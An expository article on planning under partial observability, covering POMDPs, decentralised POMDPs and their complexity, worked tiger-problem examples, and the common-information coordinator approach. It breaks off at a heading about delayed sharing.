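# Planning among agents with private information and beliefs about each other, and planning when one party alone chooses the policy

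## How does a single agent plan when it cannot see the whole situation?

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of one decision maker, the agent, that acts over a series of steps and sees the world only through noisy observations. The control theorist Karl Johan Åström worked out the basic theory in 1965. Operations researchers developed it in the following decade, and it later became a standard tool in artificial intelligence and robotics.

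Two families of models extend the single-agent partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) to several agents. In a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), a team shares one reward, but each member acts only on its own past observations and actions. In an interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), one agent plans using its beliefs about the others, including beliefs about what they believe. Economists and computer scientists also study cases in which one party sets the rules under which another acts. All of this work uses the vocabulary of the single-agent case.

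### States, actions and rewards

The simplest model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent always knows the current state of the world. An MDP has a set $S$ of possible states and a set $A$ of actions. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the expected immediate reward for taking $a$ in $s$. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

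A policy is a rule that picks the agent's actions, and in an MDP it can assign an action to each state. A good policy earns a high total reward, which is commonly calculated in one of two ways. With a finite horizon, the agent counts only the rewards of the next $k$ steps. With an infinite horizon, it multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that the sum stays finite. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out that discounting is equivalent to a fixed chance of $1-\gamma$ that the run ends at each step. Under a deadline, the best action depends on how many steps remain, while an agent with no deadline always has the same expected number of steps left and can follow one fixed rule.

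A small example from Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, shows how to calculate the value of a state. An agent walks along a corridor with three cells: left, middle and right. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell pays 1 and ends the matter, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value $V$ of standing in the middle is then

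$$V = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V,$$

so $V = 0.8/0.82$, or about 0.976. The unknown appears on both sides because a failed step puts the agent back in the same position, one step later. The general form is the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s') \Big].$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, when the agent chooses the action that maximizes this sum.

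### Hidden states and beliefs

A POMDP keeps all of this, but the agent cannot see the state. Instead, the agent receives an observation from a set $\Omega$. The observation function $O(s',a,o)$ gives the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The full model is the tuple $\langle S, A, T, R, \Omega, O \rangle$, together with a starting belief and a horizon or discount factor.

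Kaelbling and colleagues consider a robot navigating a large office building. It has a map, but its wheels slip, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. If the robot reacts only to its latest observation, it will do the same thing in every place that looks the same, even where it should act differently, so it needs memory. The complete memory is its history, the sequence of all its actions and observations so far, but this grows with every step.

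The standard solution is to replace the history with a belief, a probability distribution $b$ over the states. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, the agent computes a new belief $b'$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The agent first predicts where its action has led by summing the transition probabilities from each possible earlier state, weighted by its old belief. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each predicted state by how likely that state was to produce the observation, and dividing by the overall probability of the observation so that the new belief adds up to one.

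Suppose the world is a row of four cells, and the third is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival. The other three look identical. A move east or west works with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall does nothing. The agent starts out equally unsure between the three ordinary cells, tries to move east, and does not see the goal. Its belief over the four cells is now 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, so its belief becomes 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent is now probably in the fourth cell, past the goal and against the east wall.

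The example also shows why the agent needs to know how unsure it is, as well as its single best guess. After the first move, two cells are tied at a probability of 0.45, and the agent would have to move in opposite directions depending on which one it is in.

An agent can safely discard its history and keep only its belief. Under the Markov assumption, the future depends only on the present state and on what the agent does next. The past matters only for what it reveals about the present state, and the belief already contains all of that information. The agent can therefore use the same plan after any two histories that produce the same belief. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. If the agent has the wrong $T$ or $O$, however, its beliefs will not match the real probabilities, and discarding the history is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

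Once the belief has replaced the history, the POMDP becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs, with its own Bellman equation:

$$V(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid a,b)\,V(b_{a,o}) \Big],$$

where $b_{a,o}$ is the belief that results from taking $a$ and observing $o$. In words, the agent picks the action with the best sum of expected reward now and discounted value of its next belief, averaged over what it might observe. The equation has no special category for actions that gather information. Reading a sign on the wall is worth the time if the beliefs it leads to are worth enough more than the present one.

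There are infinitely many beliefs, so the agent cannot compute a value for each one separately. With a finite horizon, it can evaluate complete contingent plans instead. Such a plan specifies a first action and then a further action for each thing the agent might observe. Each plan has a fixed expected value in each state, so its value under a belief is the average of those values, weighted by the probability of each state. With two states, a plan's value plotted against the probability of one state is a straight line. The optimal value at each belief is the height of the highest line there, so the optimal values form a convex curve made of straight pieces. POMDP solvers find the lines that are highest at some belief and discard the rest.

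### The tiger problem

The standard teaching example, which Kaelbling and colleagues introduced in this form, has a tiger behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, with a penalty of 1, and hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. After the agent opens either door, the tiger moves to a random door and the problem starts again.

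Suppose the agent has one step left and believes with probability $p$ that the prize is behind the right-hand door. Opening that door has an expected reward of

$$10p - 100(1-p) = 110p - 100.$$

Listening always gives a reward of −1. The agent has no later step in which to use what it hears, but listening keeps it away from the tiger. Opening is better only if $110p - 100 > -1$, that is, if $p > 0.9$.

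The agent starts at 0.5. Both doors are equally likely at that point, so the starting belief cancels out of Bayes' rule. One growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is on the left, and so that the prize is on the right, to

$$\frac{0.85}{0.85 + 0.15} = 0.85.$$

A second growl from the left raises it to $0.85^2/(0.85^2 + 0.15^2)$, or about 0.97. The table shows what this does to the decision.

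| Evidence | Belief in the better door | Expected reward for opening it | Best last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 | Listen |
| One growl | 0.85 | −6.5 | Listen |
| Two matching growls | 0.97 | +6.7 | Open |

An agent that is 85% sure which door hides the tiger should still leave both doors shut. The penalty for opening the tiger's door is ten times the prize for opening the other, so a 15% chance of the penalty outweighs an 85% chance of the prize.

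With two steps left, the agent should listen first, whatever it believes. If it opens a door immediately, the tiger moves, and the agent's best final action is to listen, for a reward of −1. If it listens first, it gets the same −1 and can still open the same door afterwards, having heard one more growl. With four or more steps left, however, the optimal policy opens a door immediately for some beliefs.

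In a discounted, endless version of the game, an agent that starts with no information about where the tiger is should listen until it has heard two more growls from one side than the other, then open the opposite door. A growl from the left and a growl from the right cancel exactly, so the agent only has to remember the difference. How compact the policy is depends on the problem's numbers. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the agent needed a lead of five growls and therefore a larger memory.

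### Why another agent is more than noise

Now suppose another agent is in the building and might also open the doors. A simple approach is to treat its actions as random disturbances in the transition function. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) applies this approach to the tiger problem, assuming that at every turn the disturbance opens each door with probability 0.1 and does nothing with probability 0.8. Earlier growls become less informative, because the tiger may have moved since. A second matching growl therefore brings the belief to about 0.95, compared with 0.97 without the disturbance.

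That loss would be tolerable if the other agent acted at random with fixed probabilities. More seriously, the transition function never changes, so the agent cannot learn anything about its neighbour, however long it watches. If the neighbour is also listening for growls and opens a door once it has heard enough, it is very unlikely to open one on the first turn and much more likely to do so later. A constant probability of 0.1 is therefore too high at first and too low later.

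Garrido-Merchán sets out when the shortcut works. If the other agents follow fixed policies that respond only to the current state, and everyone can see that state, then the remaining agent faces an ordinary MDP and the shortcut is exact. If the others react to things they remember, and their memory is hidden, the problem becomes a POMDP whose hidden state includes those memories. The agent can still solve it in principle if it knows the rules they follow. If the others are learning, the transition probabilities change as they learn. Past experience then reflects policies the others no longer follow, and the usual guarantees for single-agent learning methods do not apply.

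In game theory, an agent's best response is a policy that does as well as possible for that agent while the other agents' policies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy (one policy for each agent) in which every policy is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone. A game can have several equilibria, some much better than others for every agent.

A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. The usual example is an announcement to a full room. If everyone instead gets the same news in a private letter, they all learn it, but each is unsure what the others have heard.

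### How hard is the planning problem?

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by the time or memory that they require as the input grows. To make planning fit, they turn it into a yes-or-no question: is there a policy whose expected total reward is at least some threshold $K$? Finding the best policy can be no easier than answering this. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, describe the classes that matter here:

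- **P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows like some fixed power of the input size.
- **NP** contains the problems that a machine could solve in polynomial time if it always guessed right. In practice, this means that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is slow.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
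- **NEXP** is like NP but with exponential time, so the lucky guess may itself be exponentially long.

Each class includes the ones above it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Researchers have proved that P is smaller than NEXP. Most also believe that P is smaller than NP, but nobody has proved this, or even the weaker claim that P is smaller than PSPACE.

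*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that planning in an MDP is P-complete and that finite-horizon planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. In the version of the problem that Bernstein and colleagues use, the horizon is shorter than the number of states. If the agent gets no observations, the problem is only NP-complete, because the plan is a list of actions short enough to guess and check. Observations make the plan branch, so the number of possible plans grows quickly with the horizon. With two actions and two observations, Garrido-Merchán counts about two million deterministic policies for a horizon of three steps. For ten steps, the count has more than 105,000 digits.

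A belief compresses each history into a fixed number of probabilities, but different histories usually lead to different beliefs, so the agent may still have to plan for exponentially many of them. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that, even after unlimited computation beforehand, most likely no agent can carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory as it acts. With an infinite horizon and no discounting, the threshold question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it in every case.

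These are worst-case results, and many real problems are easier. The exact method of Kaelbling and colleagues became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, but the same group found a very good approximate solution to a hallway problem with 89 states. Later methods, which sample only the beliefs an agent is likely to reach, have handled some problems with millions of states.

### Four questions

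It hardly seems worth asking who is in charge or who knows what when there is only one agent. When there are several, the answers to four questions determine what kind of problem they face.

Each agent may choose its own policy, or a central planner may write a joint policy for a whole team. Some problems may also include a principal, a party whose interests the others should serve or who sets the terms under which they act.

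*Who knows what?* Two agents can have seen different things, and each can be unsure what the other has seen.

*Who can commit?* To commit is to fix and announce a policy before the other party chooses, with no possibility of changing it later.

*Whose reward counts?* A team has one reward in common, while a principal and the agent it hires may want different things.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Two teammates with the same goal can still fail because neither knows what the other heard, and an agent that is free to choose its own policy may still have to follow rules that someone else has already set.

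## Why is planning harder when each team member sees only its own observations?

When a team shares a single reward and one planner writes everyone's instructions, the members' interests don't conflict and no member has to guess another's plan. But each member still acts only on what it has seen and done itself. Bernstein and colleagues introduced the Dec-POMDP in 2000 to model this situation.

*Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) gives a simple example in which two devices share a channel that can carry one message at a time. The team earns a point whenever exactly one device transmits. Each device sees its own queue and gets an unreliable signal of whether the last messages collided, but it cannot see the other's queue.

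### The model

A Dec-POMDP has a set $I$ of $n$ agents and a set $S$ of states. Each agent $i$ has its own set of actions $A_i$ and its own set of observations $\Omega_i$. A joint action $\mathbf{a}$ consists of one action for each agent, and a joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ of one observation for each. The transition function $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$, the reward function $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ and the observation function $O(s',\mathbf{a},\mathbf{o})$ work as they do in a POMDP, except that they depend on what all the agents do. The reward is one number for the whole team. The full model is the tuple

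$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O \rangle,$$

together with a starting belief $b_0$ and a horizon $h$. With one agent, it is an ordinary POMDP.

At each step, all the agents act at once, and each then receives its own observation. Agent $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ maps its own history to an action. The planner looks for the joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ with the highest expected total reward:

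$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) \,\Big|\, b_0, \pi \Big].$$

Most work on the model assumes that the planner computes all the policies together in advance and the agents then execute them separately. While acting, the agents know each other's policies but not each other's observations or actions. Amato, Chowdhary and colleagues (2013) point out in *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that the definition requires only that the agents can execute the policies separately. They add that agents generally do not see the reward while they act. This matters because a reward can reveal both the state and what a partner has just done.

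If the agents in a Dec-POMDP have their own rewards instead of a shared one, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game. There may then be no joint policy that is best for every agent, so game theorists look for equilibria instead. Garrido-Merchán notes that when the rewards in such a game are identical, it is a Dec-POMDP.

If the agents instead share every observation immediately, the model is a multiagent POMDP. The tuple is the same, but every agent has the same history and therefore the same belief. One planner can treat the team as a single agent that chooses joint actions, so ordinary POMDP methods apply. Sharing can never make the team do worse, because its members could always ignore what the others tell them.

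### Two agents and one tiger

Nair, Tambe and colleagues (2003), in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, adapted the tiger problem for two agents. Both stand in front of the same two doors, and each can listen, open the left door or open the right door. If both listen, each hears a growl from the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. They cannot tell each other what they heard. The team receives these rewards:

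| Joint action | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| Both open the right door | +20 | −50 |
| Both open the left door | −50 | +20 |
| They open different doors | −100 | −100 |
| One opens the right door, the other listens | +9 | −101 |
| One opens the left door, the other listens | −101 | +9 |

Opening a door together is better than opening it alone. The reward for opening the prize door is more than twice as large, and the penalty for meeting the tiger is half as large. When both agents open a door, the worst result comes from opening different ones, which brings a penalty of 100 wherever the tiger is.

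When either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door, and each agent hears a growl from a random side. An agent that was listening at the time does not find out, so it may go on adding up growls from two different tiger positions.

With three steps, a sensible joint policy is for both agents to listen twice. On the last step, an agent that has heard two growls from the same side opens the opposite door, and an agent that has heard one from each side listens again. Listening twice gives a reward of −4, and the last step gives 9.19 on average, for a total of 5.19. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) reports 5.19 as the optimal value.

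If the agents pool the same growls, they have four between them after two rounds of listening, and they open a door together unless the growls are split two and two. This earns 13.02. Without pooling, they lose more than half of that reward, only because each agent has to decide from its own two growls.

A fourth step lowers the separated team's optimal value to 4.80. The agents cannot stop early, so they must either accept the penalty for listening again or take a risk. If they listened again but ignored the extra growls, their total would drop by 2 to 3.19. The best policy uses the extra growls to recover most of that loss.

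### Why a belief about the tiger is not enough

Consider an agent on the last of the three steps that has heard two growls from the left. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left, as it did for the lone agent. The probability that its partner has also heard two growls from the left is much lower:

$$0.97 \times 0.85^2 + 0.03 \times 0.15^2 \approx 0.70.$$

The agent is almost certain about the tiger but much less sure about its partner, who may have heard one growl from each side (probability 0.255) or two from the right (0.044). If the partner opens a door only after hearing two growls from the same side, opening the right door has these possible results.

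| Partner has heard | Partner's action | If the tiger is on the left | If the tiger is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the left | Opens right | +20 (probability 0.701) | −50 (0.001) |
| One from each side | Listens | +9 (0.247) | −101 (0.008) |
| Two from the right | Opens left | −100 (0.022) | −100 (0.022) |

The average is about +11.1. The bottom row lowers it by 4.4 points, and the other two ways of meeting the tiger lower it by only 0.8 together. So a partner that has reached the opposite conclusion is a bigger danger to this agent than its own mistake about the tiger.

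If the partner always listens instead, the value of opening the right door is only

$$0.97 \times 9 - 0.03 \times 101 \approx 5.7.$$

Opening is still the best action, because listening would earn 3.7 with the first partner and −2 with the second. But opening has quite different values under the two partners' policies, even though the belief about the tiger is the same.

A different partner can also change the best action. Suppose that a faulty partner opens the left door regardless of what it hears, and the agent is still 97% sure that the tiger is behind that door. If the agent opens the right door, the team loses 100, and if it listens, the team loses about 98 on average. Its best choice is to open the left door too, which loses 48 on average.

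Nair and colleagues therefore give each agent a larger belief, which assigns a probability to each combination of world state and partner's history. In the tiger problem, there are two tiger positions and four possible partner histories after two rounds of listening, so the belief has eight entries. After ten rounds it has 2,048. If an agent knows its partner's policy, it can find a best response with standard POMDP methods. I-POMDPs deal with agents that do not know their partner's policy.

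Nair and colleagues turned this into a search method. It starts with a random joint policy, replaces each agent's policy in turn with a best response to the other's, and stops when neither policy changes. When it found each best response by checking every policy, a three-step tiger problem took 318 seconds. When it built each best response one step at a time from the larger beliefs, the same problem took less than a millisecond and a seven-step problem took 30 seconds.

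The result is a Nash equilibrium but may be a bad one. In a second version of the payoffs, Nair and colleagues removed the penalty for opening the right-hand door together when the tiger is behind it. Two agents that have heard nothing can then average 10 points per step, or 20 over two steps, by both opening that door. But if one agent always listens, the other does best to listen too, because opening a door alone loses an average of 46 points before any growls and 7.5 after one growl. The team then scores −4 over the two steps, and neither agent can improve the score by changing its policy alone. The search sometimes ended there, although restarting it from other random policies found the optimum.

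Even when two agents share a reward, improving their policies one at a time may not lead to the best joint policy. To be sure of finding it, a planner has to consider changing both policies at once, which means searching a much larger set of policy pairs.

### How many joint policies are there?

In the tiger problem, an agent hears one of two growls after each step. Its policy specifies an action for each sequence of growls it could have heard, which means one action at the first step, two at the second, four at the third, and so on. Over $h$ steps that makes $2^h - 1$ decisions with three options each, so each agent has $3^{2^h-1}$ deterministic policies, and the planner has to choose one policy per agent.

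| Horizon | Policies for one agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 2,187 | about 4.8 million |
| 4 | about 14 million | about $2 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 5 | about $6 \times 10^{14}$ | about $4 \times 10^{29}$ |

For $n$ agents that each have $|A|$ actions and $|\Omega|$ observations, the number of joint policies is

$$|A|^{\,n(|\Omega|^h-1)/(|\Omega|-1)}.$$

Adding an agent adds to the exponent in the number of joint policies, while adding a time step multiplies that exponent by roughly the number of possible observations. The number of joint policies is therefore doubly exponential in the horizon.

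Treating similar agents as interchangeable reduces only part of this difficulty. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) studies models that record how many agents take each action or see each observation, but not which ones. The size of the model and the computation needed to evaluate a joint policy then grow polynomially with the number of agents instead of exponentially, but the number of policies to choose from still grows exponentially. If the policies depend on the counts, that number grows even faster than in models that track agents individually, because each policy must cover many more possible observations.

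A single agent can use one plan for all histories that lead to the same belief. Agents in a Dec-POMDP can't do this during execution, because they have no shared belief and each agent's best action depends on what the others may have seen. A planner can recover some of this simplification by tracking an occupancy state, which is the joint distribution over world states and all agents' histories, or by imagining a coordinator who sees only the information all the agents share.

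### Why two agents are enough to make the problem NEXP-complete

Bernstein and colleagues proved that the finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete even with only two agents. The problem, as before, is to decide whether some policy earns at least a threshold $K$, with a horizon shorter than the number of states.

One half of the proof shows that the problem is in NEXP. A machine that always guesses right can write down a joint policy in exponential time, since there are only exponentially many histories. It can then calculate the policy's expected reward, which also takes at most exponential time.

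The other half translates a known NEXP-complete problem, tiling, into a Dec-POMDP. The input is a set of tile types, rules about which types may sit next to or below each other, and the size $n$ of a square board. The problem is to decide whether the whole board can be tiled legally with a particular type in the top left corner. The input gives $n$ in binary, so 11 digits are enough to describe a board with $n = 1{,}024$, which has over a million squares.

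The Dec-POMDP works like an interrogation of two suspects in separate rooms:

1. A series of coin flips picks two squares at random, one binary digit at a time. One agent sees only the digits of the first square, and the other agent only those of the second. For the board of 1,024 by 1,024, this takes 40 steps.
2. Each agent names a tile type for its own square.
3. If the two squares are the same, the answers must match. If they are neighbours, the answers must obey the rules for neighbours. If the first square is the top left corner, its agent must name the required type. The team receives 0 if the answers pass and −1 if they fail.

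If a legal tiling exists, both agents can memorise it and always receive 0. Conversely, if a joint policy has an expected reward of 0, it must pass the test for every pair of squares, because any pair can come up. The agents must then agree on every square, and their answers for neighbouring squares must obey the rules, so their shared answers form a legal tiling. Deciding whether the team can achieve an expected reward of 0 is therefore the same as deciding whether the board can be tiled.

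The Dec-POMDP also has to be small for the translation to be efficient, so it cannot have a separate state for every pair of squares. Bernstein and colleagues instead use states that track only how the two squares are related, for example whether all the digits so far are equal. The number of states therefore grows only polynomially with the number of digits in $n$. The agents' histories record the squares themselves.

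The problem is hard because neither agent knows which square the other has been asked about, so each must choose a tile that fits the other's answer for every square the other might have received. If they could compare squares before answering, they would only have to find two tiles that fit together for those squares, which is easy even when the whole board has no legal tiling.

Since P is smaller than NEXP, no algorithm can solve every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. Nobody has proved this for single-agent POMDPs. Seuken and Zilberstein add that solving a Dec-POMDP takes doubly exponential time in the worst case if, as most complexity theorists believe, NEXP contains problems that no deterministic algorithm can solve in exponential time.

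The problem stays this hard even if the agents' combined observations always reveal the exact state. Bernstein and colleagues first proved this for three agents by taking a hard two-agent problem and adding a third agent that sees everything but has only one action and cannot tell the others what it sees. They later extended the result to two agents.

With an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable under several ways of adding up the rewards, as it already is for a single agent. Rabinovich and colleagues showed in 2003 that even finding a joint policy guaranteed to be within a small margin of the best is intractable.

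Practical solvers therefore often give up such guarantees. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, plan over longer horizons by having agents remember only a window of recent observations and by discarding unpromising parts of the search. They also calculate an upper limit on the expected reward of any policy by assuming that the agents periodically learn the true state. An approximate policy falls short of the best possible one by at most the difference between this limit and its own expected reward.

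### Which cases are easier?

Some teams have a simpler problem because their members interfere with each other less or know more. Amato and colleagues list the worst-case complexity of several finite-horizon cases:

| The team's situation | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Every agent sees the full state | P-complete |
| Each agent sees and affects only its own part of the state, and has its own part of the reward | P-complete |
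| The same, but the reward depends on the agents' combined behaviour | NP-complete |
| Agents share all observations at once, free of charge | PSPACE-complete |
| Agents can send messages at a cost | NEXP-complete |
| General Dec-POMDP | NEXP-complete |

The problem is NP-complete when, for example, robots explore separate areas, each knows its own position exactly, and nothing one robot does affects another's movements or sensors. A robot's past positions tell it nothing more about where it is now, and nothing about where the others are, so its policy needs only the current step and position. Such a policy is short enough to guess and check quickly, but it is still hard to find because the reward may depend on which combination of places the robots visit.

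This case requires the robots' observations, taken together, to reveal the full state. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) left open whether independence makes the problem easier without that condition. Amato and colleagues list one such model, the networked distributed POMDP, as NEXP-complete. Its agents move and sense independently, but the state may include a part that none of them can affect, such as a moving target that several of them track. Algorithms can still often solve these problems faster in practice because each agent's reward depends only on a few neighbours.

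Communication reduces the complexity only if it is immediate, reliable and carries no penalty. If sending a message reduces the team's reward, the agents have to decide when a message is worth sending, and that decision again depends on what each thinks the others know. Seuken and Zilberstein show that a model with such messages can be written as a Dec-POMDP in which some actions are messages and some observations are messages received. The agents alternate between acting and communicating.

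### How much is sharing worth?

The complexity classes do not show how much reward a team loses by keeping its observations apart. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, measured this by solving the same problems with no sharing, partial sharing and full sharing. Under partial sharing, the agents can exchange their complete histories only in certain situations, which they can sometimes bring about by their own actions. In the tiger problem, an exchange succeeds with probability 0.75 whenever both agents listen. (The paper's appendix also gives 0.75 as the accuracy of hearing, but the reported values fit the usual 0.85.)

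| Problem and horizon | When partial sharing is possible | None | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 10 | Both listen | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| Firefighting, 5 | Both fight the fire at the same house | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box pushing, 4 | Both stand in a marked area | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 |
| Mars rovers, 6 | Both are at or beside the same undrilled site | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
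| Mars rovers, 6 | Both are at or beside the same unsurveyed site | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
| Medical evacuation, 7 | One has arrived and the other is one cell away | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

In the tiger problem, the agents have to open the same door to do well, and each holds half the evidence about which door that is. Full sharing quadruples the reward, and partial sharing provides 43% of that gain. In the firefighting problem, two agents choose which of three burning houses to visit. Partial sharing adds nothing, and even full sharing improves the total by only 0.09.

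The two Mars rows show that where agents can share may matter more than whether they can. Both rovers must drill at the same moment at a drilling site, while one rover can survey a site alone. Over six steps, a link at the drilling sites is almost as good as constant contact, and a link at the survey sites doesn't help. In the evacuation problem, an aircraft and a ship must likewise both be present to pick up or deliver a patient, and the team loses 6 points if one tries alone. Over six steps, though, the three values are nearly identical, probably because the team rarely has time to finish the delivery.

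Sharing also made the tiger problem much easier to solve. Without it, the exact solver took 1 second at horizon 8, 6 seconds at horizon 9 and 271 seconds at horizon 10. With partial or full sharing, each took less than a second. Even 271 seconds is impressive, given that the number of joint policies at horizon 10 has 977 digits. The solver groups equivalent histories and rules out most policies without evaluating them.

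In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) studied a maintenance problem in which four agents each choose whether to repair, inspect or leave alone one component of a machine. They trained the agents with several learning algorithms and compared the costs with those of a nearly optimal central planner. They call the extra cost, as a percentage of the planner's cost, the price of decentralisation.

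When the machine needed all four components, the agents did 0.3% worse than a central planner on average. When any one component was enough to keep the machine running, the average gap rose to 10.3%, and even the best algorithm did 6.3% worse. In the first case, each agent can mostly keep its own component working. In the second, the central planner maintains the two components that are cheapest to repair and lets the other two fail, so the agents have to decide which of them work and which stay idle.

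Some of the extra cost comes from the learning algorithms' mistakes rather than from missing information. One algorithm gave every agent full information about all four components but had them choose their actions separately. It also did worse than the central planner when the machine had spare components.

Under the best policy that used only local information, the agents coordinated without any messages. Agents 3 and 4 did nothing, while agents 1 and 2 each repaired their component every five steps, at different times. They had no clock, but because they never inspected anything, each agent's belief that its component had failed rose in the same way after every repair. The agent could therefore tell from its belief how much time had passed.

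## Can a team's problem be turned back into a problem for one planner?

Unlike a single agent, a member of a team cannot replace its history with a belief about the world. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) explains that the reward a member can expect depends on the policies its teammates have followed so far and will follow later, so it cannot write its own Bellman equation until someone fixes those policies. The alternative is to write one equation for the whole team, using only what every member knows.

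### Splitting what the agents know

Suppose two agents both see one shared signal, and each also sees a private signal. Every signal has two possible values, and each agent chooses between two actions. An agent can face four combinations of signals, so it has $2^4 = 16$ possible policies, and a planner who checks every pair of policies has to evaluate 256 pairs. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, point out that the planner can deal with each value of the shared signal separately. Once that value is known, an agent needs only a rule from its private signal to an action. There are four such rules, so the planner has to evaluate 16 pairs for each value of the shared signal, or 32 in total.

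The common-information approach of Nayyar and colleagues extends this idea to problems with many steps. Common information is everything that all the agents have observed and know that they have all observed. Whatever else an agent remembers is its private information. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information. Because the right action may depend on something only one agent has seen, the coordinator gives each agent a prescription rather than a specific action. A prescription is a rule that maps the agent's private information to an action.

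In Mahajan and Mannan's version of the example with two devices sharing a channel, each device has a buffer for one packet, and both learn afterwards which of them transmitted. If a device's rule uses only what is in its buffer now, the only possible prescriptions are "transmit if you have a packet" and "stay silent", because a device with an empty buffer cannot transmit. The coordinator chooses one of these for each device without knowing whether either buffer is full.

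The prescriptions also affect what everyone learns. Suppose a device has a packet with probability 0.5, a new packet arrives at each step with probability 0.2, and the device does not transmit. If its prescription was to transmit any packet it had, its buffer must have been empty, so the probability that it has a packet now is 0.2. If its prescription was to stay silent, the other device learns nothing from the silence, and the probability rises to $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. The other device can work out the right probability only if it knows which prescription was used.

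### The coordinator's POMDP

The coordinator is a single decision maker that never forgets what it has seen, and its problem is an ordinary POMDP with these parts:

- The hidden state is the state of the world together with every agent's private information.
- An action is a set of prescriptions, one for each agent.
- An observation is whatever the agents add to the common information after they act.
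- The reward is the team's reward for the actions that the prescriptions produce.

Let $s$ be the state of the world and $p_i$ the private information of agent $i$. The coordinator's belief $\Pi$ gives the probability of each combination $(s, p_1, \dots, p_n)$ in light of the common information. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule, as any POMDP agent does. If $\gamma_i$ is the prescription for agent $i$, the Bellman equation is

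$$V_t(\Pi) = \max_{\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_n} \mathbb{E}\Big[ R\big(s, \gamma_1(p_1), \dots, \gamma_n(p_n)\big) + V_{t+1}(\Pi') \,\Big|\, \Pi \Big],$$

where $\Pi'$ is the belief after the next common observation.

Solving this POMDP also solves the team's original problem. An agent's policy takes common and private information as input, and fixing the common information leaves a prescription. Every joint policy therefore corresponds to a policy for the coordinator, and vice versa. Nayyar and colleagues prove that corresponding policies earn the same expected reward.

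The team does not need a real coordinator. Before the agents separate, each receives a copy of the coordinator's policy. At every step, each agent calculates $\Pi$ from the common information, looks up everyone's prescriptions, and applies its own to what it has seen privately. The agents all get the same $\Pi$ because they calculate it the same way from the same information. They can also reconstruct the earlier prescriptions, since the common information at each step includes everything that was common before.

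The common information must never shrink. If the agents could lose part of it, the coordinator would no longer have a perfect memory, and the belief update would fail.

The coordinator must also choose all the prescriptions together. Suppose one agent's policy depended on a detail of the common record, such as whether the third shared signal was a 1. Its partner would need to remember that detail to predict what the agent would do, even if the detail was irrelevant to $\Pi$. So an analysis that fixes one agent's policy arbitrarily and then improves the other's cannot show that $\Pi$ is enough. The coordinator can have both agents ignore the detail, and Nayyar and colleagues show that the team loses nothing by this.

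When the agents share everything immediately, they have no private information. A prescription is then an action, and the coordinator's problem is a multiagent POMDP, which ordinary methods can solve.

### The tiger problem with delayed sharing

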